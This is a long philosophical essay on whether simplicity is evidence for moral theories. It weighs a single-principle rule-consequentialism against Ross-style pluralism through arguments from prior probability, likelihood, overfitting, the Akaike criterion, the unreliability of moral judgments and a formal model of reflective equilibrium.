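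Huemer objects that it is unclear how to sort philosophical theories into classes like these. Physicalism recognises a single basic kind of state, but so do at least two other theories, idealism (on which everything is mental) and neutral monism (on which the basic kind is neither mental nor physical). Dualism appears to be the only theory with exactly two kinds, so the simpler class is the larger one. Bradley replies that prior probabilities have to cover every possible kind of substance, including those that nobody believes in. With four possible kinds, four theories accept one kind and six accept two. With five possible kinds, the numbers are five and ten.

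Bradley's reply works fairly well for lists of duties. But M derives its duties from a principle about the best code, unlike a one-duty list such as "Keep your promises", which fits our judgments badly. Once we allow such principles, a great many single-principle theories may have to share the probability, and we would need to count them to know whether M's share was larger than P's. Bradley also thought that arguments from prior probability apply only when one theory is strictly more complex than the other. Neither M nor P is strictly more complex, because M has fewer principles but more technical concepts.

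### Theories that could have failed

Huemer finds the remaining account the most promising. It concerns likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if a theory is true. Suppose we know that the graph of two quantities is either a straight line or a parabola, and we have three data points. Whatever the points are, some parabola will pass as close to them as we like. But most sets of three points don't lie on a straight line. If ours do, the straight-line hypothesis has passed a test that it could easily have failed and that the parabola hypothesis could not have failed.

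The same reasoning applies when one theory allows two outcomes and another allows four. Suppose the outcomes are equally likely on each theory, and we observe one that both allow. Its probability was 1/2 on the first theory and 1/4 on the second, so the observation supports the first twice as strongly.

On this account, simplicity matters only when it makes a theory's predictions riskier. Huemer imagines a lamp and a computer that shut off at the same moment. A power failure explains this better than a blown bulb and a separate computer crash, because two separate faults could have happened at quite different times. But suppose you left both on and found them off when you returned six months later. Two separate faults are now the better explanation, since power failures are short and this one would have had to start just before you got back. The power failure is still the simpler explanation,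 but it would be odd to count that in its favor. Roche (2018) goes further in *The Perils of Parsimony* and denies that a more parsimonious theory is, other things being equal, more probable.

According to Huemer, physicalists take no more risks than dualists, because both can adjust their assumptions to fit whatever correlations scientists find between mind and body. Dualists can adjust their assumptions about the laws that connect the two, and physicalists can adjust theirs about which physical states mental states depend on. Bradley replied that physicalists do take a risk, because physicalism implies that every physical effect has a physical cause, while dualism allows exceptions. Huemer had pointed out that scientists have not yet found complete physical causes for everything in the brain. Bradley thought this was irrelevant, because the question was whether such evidence would favour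 the simpler theory if we had it. But he accepted that many philosophical theories agree about all the evidence, and that the likelihood account does not apply to them.

We can try the same test on M and P. The six verdicts from the first section could have formed 2⁶ = 64 patterns. On any sensible version of P, Priya and the walker act wrongly, since nothing weighty excuses either. The other four verdicts depend on the relative weights of P's duties. If a bruise were bad enough to make saving the drowning child wrong, taking the medicine would also have to be wrong, but otherwise these four verdicts can vary freely. That leaves 12 patterns. If they were equally likely, the probability of the actual pattern on P would be 1/12.

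M seems to make a riskier prediction, since its code settles all six cases once we know how people would behave. If the code gives the actual pattern of verdicts, that pattern had a probability of 1 on M, and the evidence favours M by 12 to 1. But Hooker's guesses about how people would behave can be adjusted too. If M's defender chooses her guesses to get the verdicts she wants, M is just as flexible as P.

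If psychologists established, without relying on moral judgments, that a more demanding rule on helping really is too hard to teach, M would have passed a test that it could have failed. It is hard to see how P could pass such a test, because we seem able to weigh its duties only by relying on moral judgments.

### Sober's caution and Lange's defence

Sober was more cautious than Huemer. His chapter comes from *Ockham's Razors*, which examines what justifies appeals to parsimony before turning to particular arguments from science and philosophy. According to Lange, Sober found many philosophical arguments that do not meet the standard of the justified scientific ones, and relatively few that do. He left open that parsimony might have a role in philosophy that it lacks in science, or that it might work in science for reasons he had not identified. But he admitted some doubt about arguments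 that "float free" from the scientific justifications he could understand.

Lange thinks Huemer and Sober considered too narrow a range of examples, since all of theirs are about what exists. Philosophers also try to state the norms behind a social practice, such as our practice of deciding who knows what. Such an account, called a rational reconstruction, should explain what made past judgments correct and how to continue the practice correctly. Theories of right and wrong fit this description well, though Lange doesn't use them as an example.

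One of his two examples comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. If someone keeps asking for our reasons, we eventually reach beliefs that need no further support. Some of these are true by definition, and others are plain facts, such as that there have been black dogs. Quine's opponent Rudolf Carnap thought the two groups get this status from different sources, while Quine thought they get it from the same one. Lange argues that it would be a coincidence if two separate sources gave beliefs exactly the same status, and that the evidence therefore favours Quine's simpler account.

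His other example is scientific explanation. Lange lists eleven supposed varieties, and some philosophers hope a single theory will cover them all. He thinks simplicity counts for less here than in Quine's case. Being an explanation is a loose sort of achievement, so it is not very surprising if several sources can produce it. If there were only one source, we would not expect explanations to look so varied.

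Both considerations weaken the case for M. P's duties have something in common, since breaking any of them counts against an act, but this shared feature may be as loose as that of being an explanation. A monist could reply that wrong acts share more than that, because they typically call for blame, guilt and apology. Even so, keeping a promise and rescuing a stranger look like very different things to owe someone, which we would expect more if the two duties had separate sources than if they had the same one.

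Lange also argues from precedent. In 1905 Einstein noted that moving a magnet past a conductor produces the same current as moving the conductor past the magnet, although physicists explained the two currents differently. He proposed a single explanation for both. Many striking similarities have turned out to have a common explanation, and Lange thinks each such discovery is some evidence that the next similarity will have one too. The evidence is stronger if we have reason to think the explanations will be alike.

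Precedent can also count against simplicity. Lange cites Wesley Salmon's remark that in anthropology and sociology a very simple hypothesis may seem implausible because it is likely to be an oversimplification. A monist who argues from precedent therefore has to show that duties are more like electric currents than like the subject matter of sociology.

### Zhao's argument from coincidence

Zhao applies the likelihood account directly to moral theories, starting from an example of Sober's. Two students hand in essays that match word for word. A perfect match is almost impossible if they worked separately, but easy to explain if they worked together. So we should conclude that they worked together, unless we have very strong reasons to think otherwise. A common cause is simpler than two separate causes, and here it is also more probable.

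The moral counterpart of the matching essays is that several kinds of act are all wrong. Zhao mentions injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return a kindness. A pluralist attributes these facts to separate duties, while a monist attributes them to a shared feature, perhaps that such acts typically cause suffering. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Monism and pluralism are both consistent with the moral facts.
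2. If pluralism is true, each of n possible duties might or might not have been a real one. There were therefore 2ⁿ possible patterns of moral fact.
3. If monism is true, a single feature settles every case. With m candidate features, there were only m possible patterns.
4. In each group, exactly one pattern matches the actual facts.
5. So if m is much smaller than 2ⁿ, the actual facts were much more probable on monism than on pluralism.
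6. So monism is now more probable than pluralism, unless pluralism was drastically more plausible beforehand.

The step from 4 to 5 requires the further assumption that the patterns within each group were equally probable. Ross listed seven basic duties, so let n be 7, and suppose that there are 20 candidate features. The probability of the facts is then 1/128 on pluralism and 1/20 on monism, a ratio of 6.4 in favour of monism. Someone who began with even odds should now give monism a probability of about 86 per cent. But someone who began with odds of 10 to 1 for pluralism should still favour pluralism, by 10 to 6.4.

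The result also depends heavily on m, the number of candidate features. If m is 200, the probability of the facts given monism falls to 1/200 and the ratio falls to 0.64, which favours pluralism. The evidence favours pluralism once m exceeds 128 for seven duties, or 8 for P's three duties.

| Possible duties (n) | Candidate features (m) | Probability of the facts on pluralism | Probability of the facts on monism | Ratio in favour of monism | Monism's final probability, starting from even odds | Monism's final probability, starting from 10 to 1 against |
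|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1/8 | 1/20 | 0.4 | 29% | 4% |
| 7 | 20 | 1/128 | 1/20 | 6.4 | 86% | 39% |
| 7 | 200 | 1/128 | 1/200 | 0.64 | 39% | 6% |
| 20 | 200 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/200 | About 5,243 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

### How to spread the prior probability

Ross defended a particular list of duties, not pluralism in general. If his list is correct, all seven kinds of act are certain to count as breaches of duty, so the list has a likelihood of 1, the same as a single principle that fits the facts. Lange makes the corresponding point about the essays. The hypothesis that the students worked separately and happened to choose the same words also makes the match certain.

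Huemer had already answered this objection for lines and parabolas. A specific theory has a higher likelihood but a lower prior probability, because it is one of many versions of a more general theory. If monism and pluralism each start with a probability of 1/2, Ross's list gets 1/128 of pluralism's half, or about 0.4 per cent, and the single principle that fits gets 1/20 of monism's half, or 2.5 per cent. The ratio is again 6.4.

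But one theory was already more probable than the other, by the same ratio, before we considered any moral facts. The facts eliminate the other 127 lists and the other 19 principles, and they raise the probabilities of the two remaining theories by the same factor. Zhao's argument can therefore be no better than the way it assigns prior probabilities.

The argument assumes that, if pluralism is true, each kind of act independently has a probability of one half of being wrong. This leads to odd results when we add innocent acts. Adding thirteen more kinds, such as whistling and wearing blue, brings n to 20. If one feature gives the right answer in all 20 cases, the ratio in favour of monism is above 5,000, even with 200 candidate features. But no pluralist would have expected whistling to be wrong with a probability of one half.

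A pluralist might instead give each of the original seven kinds of act a 0.9 probability of being wrong. The probability that all seven are wrong is then 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, nearly ten times monism's 1/20. A monist could reply by giving half of monism's prior probability to a principle about suffering that fits the facts, which would make the two sides roughly equal. But if either bases these expectations on her considered judgments, she is using those judgments twice.

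Even someone with no such expectations could treat each possible number of wrong kinds, from none to seven, as equally likely, instead of each of the 128 patterns. The probability that all seven are wrong is then 1/8, and with 20 candidate features the evidence favours pluralism by 2.5 to 1. Both assignments of probability look neutral, but they give opposite results.

There is also a problem on the monist side, because seven kinds of act allow only 128 patterns, so 200 features can't all produce different ones. If several features match the facts, the probability of the facts on monism is the number of matching features divided by m. If Parfit was right that his three theories support the same verdicts, and three of the 200 features match, the ratio is 1.92 and the evidence favours monism after all. M itself comes in many versions, and two that set "nearly everyone" at 90 and 91 per cent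 will rarely disagree.

So the answer depends on the proportion of candidate features that match the facts. To estimate that proportion, we have to decide which features are candidates. We could invent any number of artificial features, such as causing suffering on a day other than Tuesday. Excluding them requires a way to tell natural features from artificial ones, which is the same unsolved problem we met with "harmise".

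Extra matching features also strengthen the case for monism but not for M. If three features out of 20 match, the ratio in favour of monism rises from 6.4 to 19.2. But M, as one of the three, still has only 1/20 of monism's prior probability, so the ratio in its favour over Ross's list is still 6.4. We could therefore have good evidence that some single principle lies behind our duties and much weaker evidence for any particular one.

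### Coincidence among necessary truths

The students could have written different essays, but many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been different. A moral principle also doesn't cause acts to be wrong in the way that a plan to cheat causes two essays to match. It is therefore unclear what it means to assign a probability, given pluralism, to the claim that injuring people is wrong.

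One answer is that the probability measures our uncertainty. A mathematician can think that a conjecture is probably true, even though it is either necessarily true or necessarily false. However, the usual rules of probability require certainty about every logical truth. If that requirement covered all necessary truths, the facts would have a probability of 1 on every theory. Lange suggests that mathematical and metaphysical necessities may be exempt because they are not narrowly logical. He adds that Sober was willing to treat the fact that 13 is prime as if it were an observation.

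Lange also gives an example of an apparent coincidence that doesn't involve causes. By 1695 Leibniz had noticed that the formula for expanding (f + g)ⁿ has the same form as the formula for differentiating a product n times. Neither formula could have been different, but he suspected that the similarity was no accident. Much later, mathematicians found that both formulas follow from a more general theorem. So a monist may be able to treat the similarity between different wrongs as evidence of a common source, even if all the facts involved are necessary.

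She still has to imagine what she would have expected if she hadn't known any moral facts. A person in that position wouldn't know whether suffering mattered, and it is hard to see how she could list 20 candidate features.

The argument also works only if the possible duties are independent of one another. If the students worked separately, we could infer very little about one student's choice of words from the other's. Separate duties may not be independent in this way. A pluralist could think that if it is wrong to injure people, it is probably also wrong to abandon them, even though neither duty derives from the other. Learning that one kind of act was wrong would then make her more confident that the next was wrong too, so finding that all seven were wrong would surprise her much less than seven heads in a row.

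The match between duties is also much less striking than the match between the essays. Two identical thousand-word essays agree at every word, but the seven kinds of act agree only in being wrong. This is more like two students giving the same answers to seven true-or-false questions. If both were guessing, that would happen one time in 128, so a teacher would have some reason to suspect that they had worked together, but far less than with the essays.

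### Whether realists should expect morality to be simple

Zhao accepts that realists can reasonably start from different prior odds. Moral naturalists think moral facts are part of the natural world, and they tend to expect simple moral theories because they believe the natural world tends to have simple explanations. Non-naturalists think the moral domain is entirely separate from the natural world, so the simplicity of nature gives them no reason to expect morality to be simple. Zhao thinks this explains why naturalists are more sympathetic to unified theories, while many non-naturalists are particularists.

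But lacking a reason to expect simplicity doesn't give a non-naturalist a reason to expect complexity. If she starts with even odds and accepts the argument with n = 7 and m = 20, she should end up about 86 per cent confident in monism. To remain a pluralist, she needs prior odds of more than 6.4 to 1 in favour of pluralism. She might defend those odds by saying that promises and harms obviously matter in their own right, but that is a considered judgment, so it belongs with the evidence and not with the prior odds.

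The naturalist's expectation is also open to question. If moral facts are natural facts, they are presumably facts about people and societies, and Salmon's warning about oversimplification applies to such facts. The simplicity of the laws of physics may be a poor guide to how simple they are.

A realist of either kind could instead treat simplicity as a basic guide that needs no further justification. Chen (2023), in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, takes this view of physics. He thinks physical laws are strikingly simple, although there is no reason, prior to experience, why they had to be. A hugely complicated law that specifies every detail of the actual universe would fit all our evidence, and so would be a rival to Einstein's theory of gravity. To rule out such rivals, Chen proposes a basic principle that favours simple laws, and he defends it by arguing that it is useful elsewhere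 in physics, such as in supporting induction.

The complicated rival to Einstein's theory resembles C, which just lists the six verdicts. A basic principle in favour of simplicity would give a moral realist a reason to reject C. It would help less with M and P, because Chen's principle is deliberately vague and becomes precise only within a particular field, and moral philosophers have no agreed measure of simplicity. Physicists can also point to successful theories that the principle helped them find. A pluralist who doesn't adopt the principle in ethics gives up nothing comparable.

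Chen also warns that a careless preference for simple theories can break the rules of probability. If one theory implies another, the first can't be more probable than the second, however simple it is. M's defender claims that her principle, together with the facts about how people would behave, implies duties to keep promises, to avoid harm and to help. If she is right, M combined with those facts can't be more probable than the claim that we have these three duties, which leaves open whether they have a common source. Simplicity could make M more probable than P only because P also denies that they have one.

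## How much fit to give up for simplicity when moral judgments may be wrong

So far we have discussed the arguments for simplicity as if all our considered judgments were correct, but some probably aren't. If a person makes 20 judgments, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. With 100 judgments, the chance is over 99 per cent. A theory that fits all 100 will almost certainly fit at least one mistaken judgment, so a simpler theory that fits slightly fewer could be closer to the truth.

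### Curve fitting and overfitting

Scientists have the same problem when they draw a curve through a set of measurements. Suppose a spring stretches by 10 millimetres for each weight that hangs from it. A student measures the stretch with one, two, three and four weights, but each measurement is wrong by a millimetre, and she records 11, 19, 31 and 39 millimetres.

She could draw the straight line that comes closest to these points. A line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height, and this one misses every point, but by no more than 1.2 millimetres. Or she could draw a cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers and can pass exactly through all four points. If she then hangs six weights from the spring, it stretches 60 millimetres. The line predicts 58.6 millimetres and the cubic curve predicts 11.

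The cubic curve does badly because the student has adjusted it to match her errors as well as the spring's behaviour. This is called overfitting. It happens when someone adds parameters or exceptions to a theory until it matches even the errors in its data, which makes it do worse on new cases. Parameters are adjustable numbers, like the weights in M and P.

In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), a draft chapter of his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), the philosopher Timothy Williamson describes how overfitting can continue indefinitely. A curve with enough parameters can pass through any finite number of points. The old curve usually misses new measurements, but a curve with still more parameters will fit them all. The successive curves need not get closer to the truth. They also don't help anyone find mistakes, because no measurement looks out of place on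 a curve that passes through every point.

Williamson thinks philosophers have done something similar with the concept of knowledge. For decades they answered each counterexample to a definition by adding a clause, and then found new counterexamples to the longer definition. A moral philosopher who adds an exception for every awkward case runs the same risk. The opposite mistake is underfitting, which the student would make if she drew a flat line at 25 millimetres. That line is simpler than a sloping one but ignores the weights.

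### The Akaike criterion

To avoid both mistakes, we need to know how many parameters are worth having. Philosophers had generally thought that the data couldn't settle this, and that the answer depended on background theories or a prior preference for simplicity. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories...*, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober (1994) argued that the data can help, using a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973.

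A theory usually fits the data that someone used to adjust it better than it will fit new data. Akaike found that, under certain assumptions, the average difference is about one unit for each adjustable parameter. The units are those of log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability of the data on the best-fitting version of the theory. We can therefore estimate how well a theory will do on new data as follows:

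estimated accuracy = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

Suppose a person has given 20 verdicts, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. A simple theory with one parameter conflicts with two of them, and a complex theory with six parameters conflicts with none. If the complex theory is true, each verdict had a probability of 0.95, so the log-likelihood is 20 × ln 0.95, or about −1.0. If the simple theory is true, two of the verdicts had a probability of 0.05, so the log-likelihood is 18 × ln 0.95 + 2 × ln 0.05, or about −6.9.

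The complex theory leads in fit by 5.9. It has five more parameters, so we subtract 5 from its lead, and it wins by 0.9. But if each verdict has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, its lead in fit is only 4.4, and the simple theory wins by 0.6 after the same subtraction. The two theories tie when the chance of error is about 7.6 per cent.

| Chance that a verdict is wrong | Complex theory's lead | Lead after the penalty of 5 | Winner | Most parameters worth adding to remove one miss |
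|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 4.2 | Complex | 4 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 0.9 | Complex | 2 |
| 10% | 4.4 | −0.6 | Simple | 2 |
| 20% | 2.8 | −2.2 | Simple | 1 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −3.3 | Simple | 0 |

If the theories fit equally well, the simpler one scores better on the criterion, whatever the chance of error. This is a reason to use simplicity as a tie-breaker, but only between theories that might disagree about new cases. If M and P agree on every case that anyone will ever judge, they will be equally accurate, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer M.

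The criterion also supports trading some fit for simplicity, though not much. For example, P fits our judge's verdict that Molly must give up her fortune, and M doesn't. If we count one weight for M and two for P, P's extra weight adds a penalty of only 1, so P scores better unless the chance of error is above about 27 per cent.

### What the criterion assumes

Moral theories may not meet the assumptions behind these calculations. The estimate is reliable only with plenty of data, and 20 verdicts are not many. A statistical correction for small samples would raise the penalty in the example from 5 to about 8, and the simple theory would then win even with a 5 per cent chance of error. But statisticians derived that correction for measurements with bell-shaped errors, not for yes-or-no verdicts.

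The new data also have to come from the same source as the old. A good score on four weights doesn't guarantee accurate predictions when a student hangs a hundred from the spring, because the spring may break. Moral philosophers often want to apply their theories to cases quite unlike the ones they started with, such as those involving new technology or enormous numbers of people.

Williamson concludes that the number of parameters is only a rough sign of whether a theory is too flexible, and that in philosophy we usually can't count parameters at all. He notes that mathematicians can encode any finite list of real numbers in a single number, so a theory with six parameters can always be rewritten with one. The count can mislead even for familiar curves. A wave has only three parameters (its height, frequency and starting point), but with a high enough frequency it can fit data that a cubic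 curve with four parameters also fits. Scientists would choose the cubic curve if they had no reason to expect waves.

Forster and Sober noticed another difficulty. After adjusting the complex theory to fit the 20 verdicts, its defender could write the six numbers into its principles and claim that nothing remains to adjust, which would keep the perfect fit without a penalty. Forster and Sober replied that this misuses the criterion, because when you choose a theory for its fit to the data, you should expect that fit to exaggerate its accuracy. The penalty therefore depends on how someone arrived at the theory. M's one principle may also contain hidden adjustments, if philosophers chose phrases such as "nearly everyone" with familiar cases in mind.

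Finally, we need to know how often moral judgments are wrong, and the evidence has to come from something other than counting a theory's misses. The person appears to have made no mistakes in 20 judgments if we count by the complex theory, and two if we count by the simple one. If we use these two error rates in the calculation, the complex theory leads by 6.5 and wins.

### Evidence that moral judgments are unreliable

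The economist Robin Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, treated reflective equilibrium as a kind of curve fitting, in which intuitions about cases are the data and moral principles are the curve. He then looked for signs of error in one group of intuitions, the strong feelings many people have that it is wrong to deny medical care to the poor. He argued that such feelings evolved because caring for the sick showed loyalty to allies, though he acknowledged that no account of their evolution was widely accepted.

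If Hanson is right, these intuitions depend on accidental features of our ancestors' lives and favour ourselves or our own group without our noticing. Philosophers commonly treat both as signs of error. Hanson suggested that we fit our principles mainly to more trustworthy intuitions and then extend those principles to health care. He thought that the more error we expect, the more we should prefer simple principles that depend less on context. This might lead us to a principle as simple as utilitarianism, but it need not.

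Discounting a group of intuitions can help several theories at once. Our judge might distrust her verdicts about how much people have to give away, since someone who would rather keep her money has a motive to think the nurse has done enough. If she discounts all such verdicts, she loses both her objection to M, which was based on Molly, and one of her objections to utilitarianism, which was based on the nurse.

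Nick Beckstead (2013) developed Hanson's suggestion in his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He gave three kinds of evidence that moral judgments are unreliable. People in the past confidently accepted practices such as slavery. Psychologists have found that irrelevant factors influence our judgments. Philosophers have found sets of deeply held moral convictions that can't all be true.

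Beckstead's argument is Bayesian. When we expect more errors, fit is weaker evidence and a theory's prior probability matters more. In the example with 20 verdicts, the evidence favours the complex theory by 361 to 1 if the chance of error is 5 per cent, by 81 to 1 if it is 10 per cent, and by 16 to 1 if it is 20 per cent. Someone who started with odds of 100 to 1 for the simple theory would give it up in the first case and keep it in the other two.

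One of Beckstead's examples is very close to the choice between M and P. He imagined someone undecided between rule-consequentialism and a pluralist theory that fits better but has more adjustable parameters. If she learned that moral error was more common than she had thought, she might move significantly towards rule-consequentialism.

This works only if her prior probabilities already favour simple theories. If she starts with odds of 3 to 1 for pluralism, perhaps because she thinks human life is complicated, distrusting her judgments about cases will make her rely more on those odds. Beckstead said he was not trying to defend simplicity, and noted that Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin doubt its value in ethics. The Akaike penalty of 5 has the same effect as prior odds of about 148 to 1 for the simple theory. A Bayesian would need to justify such odds, and the arguments from prior probability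 in the previous section don't come close to doing so for M.

Like Weatherson, Beckstead concluded that a few counterexamples shouldn't defeat an otherwise good theory. His advice doesn't depend on a preference for simplicity. Suppose the evidence favours a theory by 10 to 1, and we then find a counterexample. If judgments of that kind are right 60 per cent of the time, the counterexample should reduce the odds only to about 6.7 to 1.

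He made an exception for counterexamples that are both very clear and very different from the cases people had in mind when they accepted the theory. He gave one against the view that higher average well-being is always better. Suppose everyone in a population suffers terribly, and we add many people who suffer slightly less. The average goes up, so the view has the absurd implication that the outcome is better.

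### When many judgments share the same error

The calculations with 20 verdicts treated errors as independent. But Beckstead compared moral judgment to a compass set to point in the wrong direction. Averaging many readings helps us find north when a compass wobbles at random, but when it is set wrong, more readings only make us more confident in the wrong answer.

A simple theory's failures can be less serious when the judgments it contradicts might all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the two verdicts the simple theory misses are both about giving away money, and a single bias would make both wrong. If the chance of such a bias is 5 per cent, the complex theory's lead falls from 5.9 to 2.9, which is less than the penalty of 5. Ten more verdicts of the same kind would add nothing to its lead. Beckstead used this point to answer the objection that some theories get whole families of cases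 wrong.

However, shared errors also weaken the argument from overfitting. The student's cubic curve failed on new measurements because her errors were random. If her ruler had been a centimetre too short at one end, the same error would have appeared whenever she used that end. A curve with an extra parameter for that error would have predicted her future measurements well but still been wrong about the spring.

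Audrey Powers (2025), in *Moral Overfitting*, gives a moral example of this kind, although she describes it as overfitting. Kant's principle that we must always treat humanity as an end, and never merely as a means, doesn't mention men or women. Yet Kant accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. Powers doesn't claim to know how he reached this view, but she suggests we can think of it as an extra parameter. People around him found unequal marriages unremarkable, and a theory that ranked husbands above wives would match their judgments.

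Powers finds four faults with a theory like this. The addition is ad hoc, and it makes the theory flexible enough to fit almost anything. The theory also makes bad predictions about new cases, such as whether it is acceptable to pay women less, and it doesn't help us notice which of our original judgments were wrong.

But the Akaike criterion would probably have recommended the addition. An extra parameter lowers a theory's score by 1 point, while matching one more verdict raises it by 2.9 points if the chance of error is 5 per cent. Kant's neighbours would have given the same verdict about one marriage after another, so the gain would soon have been very large. The neighbours would probably have accepted unequal pay too, so the theory with the addition was good at predicting people's judgments even though it was bad at predicting what was actually right.

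Scientists can often tell these apart. Powers points out that if you forecast clouds and the sky is clear, you know your model has failed. If your moral theory implies that a bystander should divert a runaway trolley, you have nothing similar to look at. We can only ask for another judgment, which may have the same bias. She sets aside the question of how we could check a moral theory's predictions against the moral facts, but the argument from overfitting depends heavily on the answer.

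Kant believed that wives should obey their husbands. Hanson's signs of error would have been more useful to him than a count of parameters, because this belief benefited the men who held it and they didn't recognise it as self-serving. That is a reason to distrust the belief, however many people share it and however simple the resulting theory is.

Williamson worries about errors that nearly everyone shares. He calls a method "error-fragile", a term from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, if a single mistake can do great damage. Rejecting a theory for good after one counterexample is error-fragile. Asking other people to judge the same case protects us against individual slips but not against errors from heuristics, the mental shortcuts that all humans use. If a shortcut gives the wrong answer, people will independently make the same mistake.

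Still, Williamson requires philosophers to do more to dismiss a counterexample than say that it might come from a faulty shortcut. He asks defenders of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief to identify the shortcut, give independent evidence that people use it, show how it produces the verdict they want to reject, and explain why "know" nevertheless refers to justified true belief. As far as he knows, nobody has made a promising attempt.

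To dismiss the verdict on Molly, a defender of M should meet at least the first three of these demands. She might suggest that we find it easy to be generous with other people's money. To support this, she could test whether people give a different verdict when they imagine the fortune is their own.

### Restricting the cases instead

Powers accepts that overfitting is a danger but thinks a simpler model is preferable only if it matches its rival in every other relevant respect. A more complex model might explain more or cover more cases, and she doesn't see an obvious way to weigh these advantages against its complexity.

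She considers two other methods that scientists use. They can set aside part of their data and use it to test the finished model. But moral philosophers may not have enough good data to spare, and it is unclear which judgments they should set aside. Scientists can also distrust a model that disagrees with most others. In ethics, that would amount to settling disputes by counting how many theories are on each side.

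Powers therefore proposes restricting the cases a theory has to fit. She would give priority to cases that we can generate with a simple rule and that all call for the same kind of evaluation. Her model is the literature on knowledge, where her students can invent new examples of beliefs that are justified but true by luck in about five minutes.

In ethics, her rule is roughly to describe a situation in which someone can harm one person to save many. This covers both a bystander who can divert a trolley from five people towards one and someone who can push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. If a model of such choices gives a bad answer about the bridge case, we should be willing to revise the model.

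Powers is less sure about the Tractor Case, which the philosopher Frances Kamm invented. A trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading towards five people. Turning the trolley away from the five kills one person, and the collision with that person also stops the tractor. In a second version, the trolley presses a switch as it turns, and the switch, not the collision, stops the tractor. Powers thinks we might have to complicate the rule to account for these cases. If a model gives a strange answer about them, perhaps we should conclude that it was never meant to cover them.

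This proposal is meant only for models, which can be useful without being entirely true. Powers accepts that a true moral law would have to give the right answer about tractors too. So someone who claims that M is the true moral theory can't use her argument to dismiss a counterexample for being elaborate.

The restriction is also hard to apply. Both versions of the Tractor Case involve harming one person to save many, so her rule, as stated, seems to cover them. They are elaborate because they are designed to differ mainly in whether the death of the one helps to save the five. Comparing them is a way to find out whether that difference matters, as a scientist changes one variable at a time. The restriction would not have helped with Kant either, because cases about marriage are ordinary, easy to generate and all open to moral evaluation.

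Restricting the cases can also bring back the trade-off in another form. Suppose we exclude the two verdicts that the simple theory misses in the example with 20 verdicts. Both theories now fit the remaining 18, and simplicity breaks the tie. The result is the same as if we had given up two verdicts for simplicity. To avoid this, we would have to decide which cases to exclude before we knew which theory excluding them would help. Powers doesn't offer a general test for when a rule is too complicated, and she allows that some cases like Kamm's may turn out to be very important.

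### Whether the attraction of simplicity is itself a bias

If we distrust verdicts about cases, we should also ask how far to trust our attraction to simple principles. Beckstead thought that judgments about general principles, too, were less reliable than most people believe. A philosopher who has defended a principle for years has a reason to want it to be true, and anyone may mistake the satisfaction of understanding a theory for evidence that it is correct. Distrusting our verdicts makes us rely more on our prior probabilities, so an error in the priors matters more.

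Kant's principle about humanity is better without his addition about husbands, but that is no evidence that simple principles are generally safer. "Wives must obey their husbands" is also a short and simple rule, and someone who started from it would have had to add exceptions to get closer to the truth.

An opponent of M could try to explain away its appeal, just as M's defender tries to explain away the verdict on Molly. It is fair to make Williamson's demands of both. The opponent should say what the bias is, show that people have it, and explain how it makes M look better than it is. Otherwise both sides have reason to be less confident, but not to change their minds about which theory is better.

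### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Curve fitting treats judgments as fixed data, even when we expect some of them to be wrong. In reflective equilibrium, a person revises her judgments as well as her theory. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun, 2021) describes a formal model of this process that a computer can run.

The model starts with a fixed set of sentences about some topic, together with the logical relations between them. The person accepts some of the sentences, which are her commitments, and chooses others as the principles of her theory. Beisbart and colleagues measure three things:

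- Account is how well the theory agrees with her current commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply it, and also if the theory implies something that she doesn't accept.
- Systematicity is how much the theory implies relative to its number of principles. It rises with the number of implications and falls with the number of principles.
- Faithfulness is how well her current commitments preserve the ones she started with. It falls if she drops or denies an initial commitment, but not if she adds a new one.

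Her position as a whole gets a score, Z, which is a weighted sum of the three measures. The weights are numbers that add up to 1:

Z = (weight of account × account) + (weight of systematicity × systematicity) + (weight of faithfulness × faithfulness)

Suppose our judge can either accept P and keep her verdict on Molly, or accept M and revise it. In both positions, her theory agrees fully with her commitments. The measures in the table are invented.

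| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Z with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, keeping the verdict on Molly | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| M, revising the verdict on Molly | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

With these measures, M wins whenever systematicity has more weight than faithfulness. If the judge thinks that her initial judgments contain many errors, she might reasonably give faithfulness a low weight. The model makes this trade-off precise but leaves the choice of weights open. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several sets of weights lead to the same best positions, any average of those sets does too. People who disagree about the weights can therefore sometimes show that their disagreement doesn't affect which positions are best.

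The model also includes a procedure for reaching an equilibrium. The person finds the theory that scores highest with her current commitments, then the commitments that score highest with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Suppose she starts by accepting three sentences and adopts a principle that implies all three and the denial of a fourth. At the next step, she also accepts the principle and that denial. Her theory then accounts for her commitments better, and she has kept all her initial ones.

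The process always ends, because the number of possible positions is finite and no step lowers the score. But she may stop at a position that isn't the best available, since she changes only her theory or only her commitments at each step, and a better position might require her to change both at once.

The model doesn't solve the problem of vocabulary. Any sentence in the initial set can serve as a principle, so if the set includes "do only what is dutiful", P can become a theory with one principle. The measure of systematicity is therefore meaningful only after someone has decided which sentences to include.

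Beisbart and colleagues tested the model on a small example with seven sentences and their negations, and offered the results only as evidence that it could work. Andreas Freivogel and Sebastian Cacean (2024) then ran much more thorough simulations in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. Related work compared the model with more conservative procedures, which make smaller changes to a person's initial commitments. The model did better for some weights, and the most successful weights generally emphasised account and systematicity. However, one of the standards of success was itself a kind of simplicity, so this is weak evidence that favouring simple theories leads to the truth.

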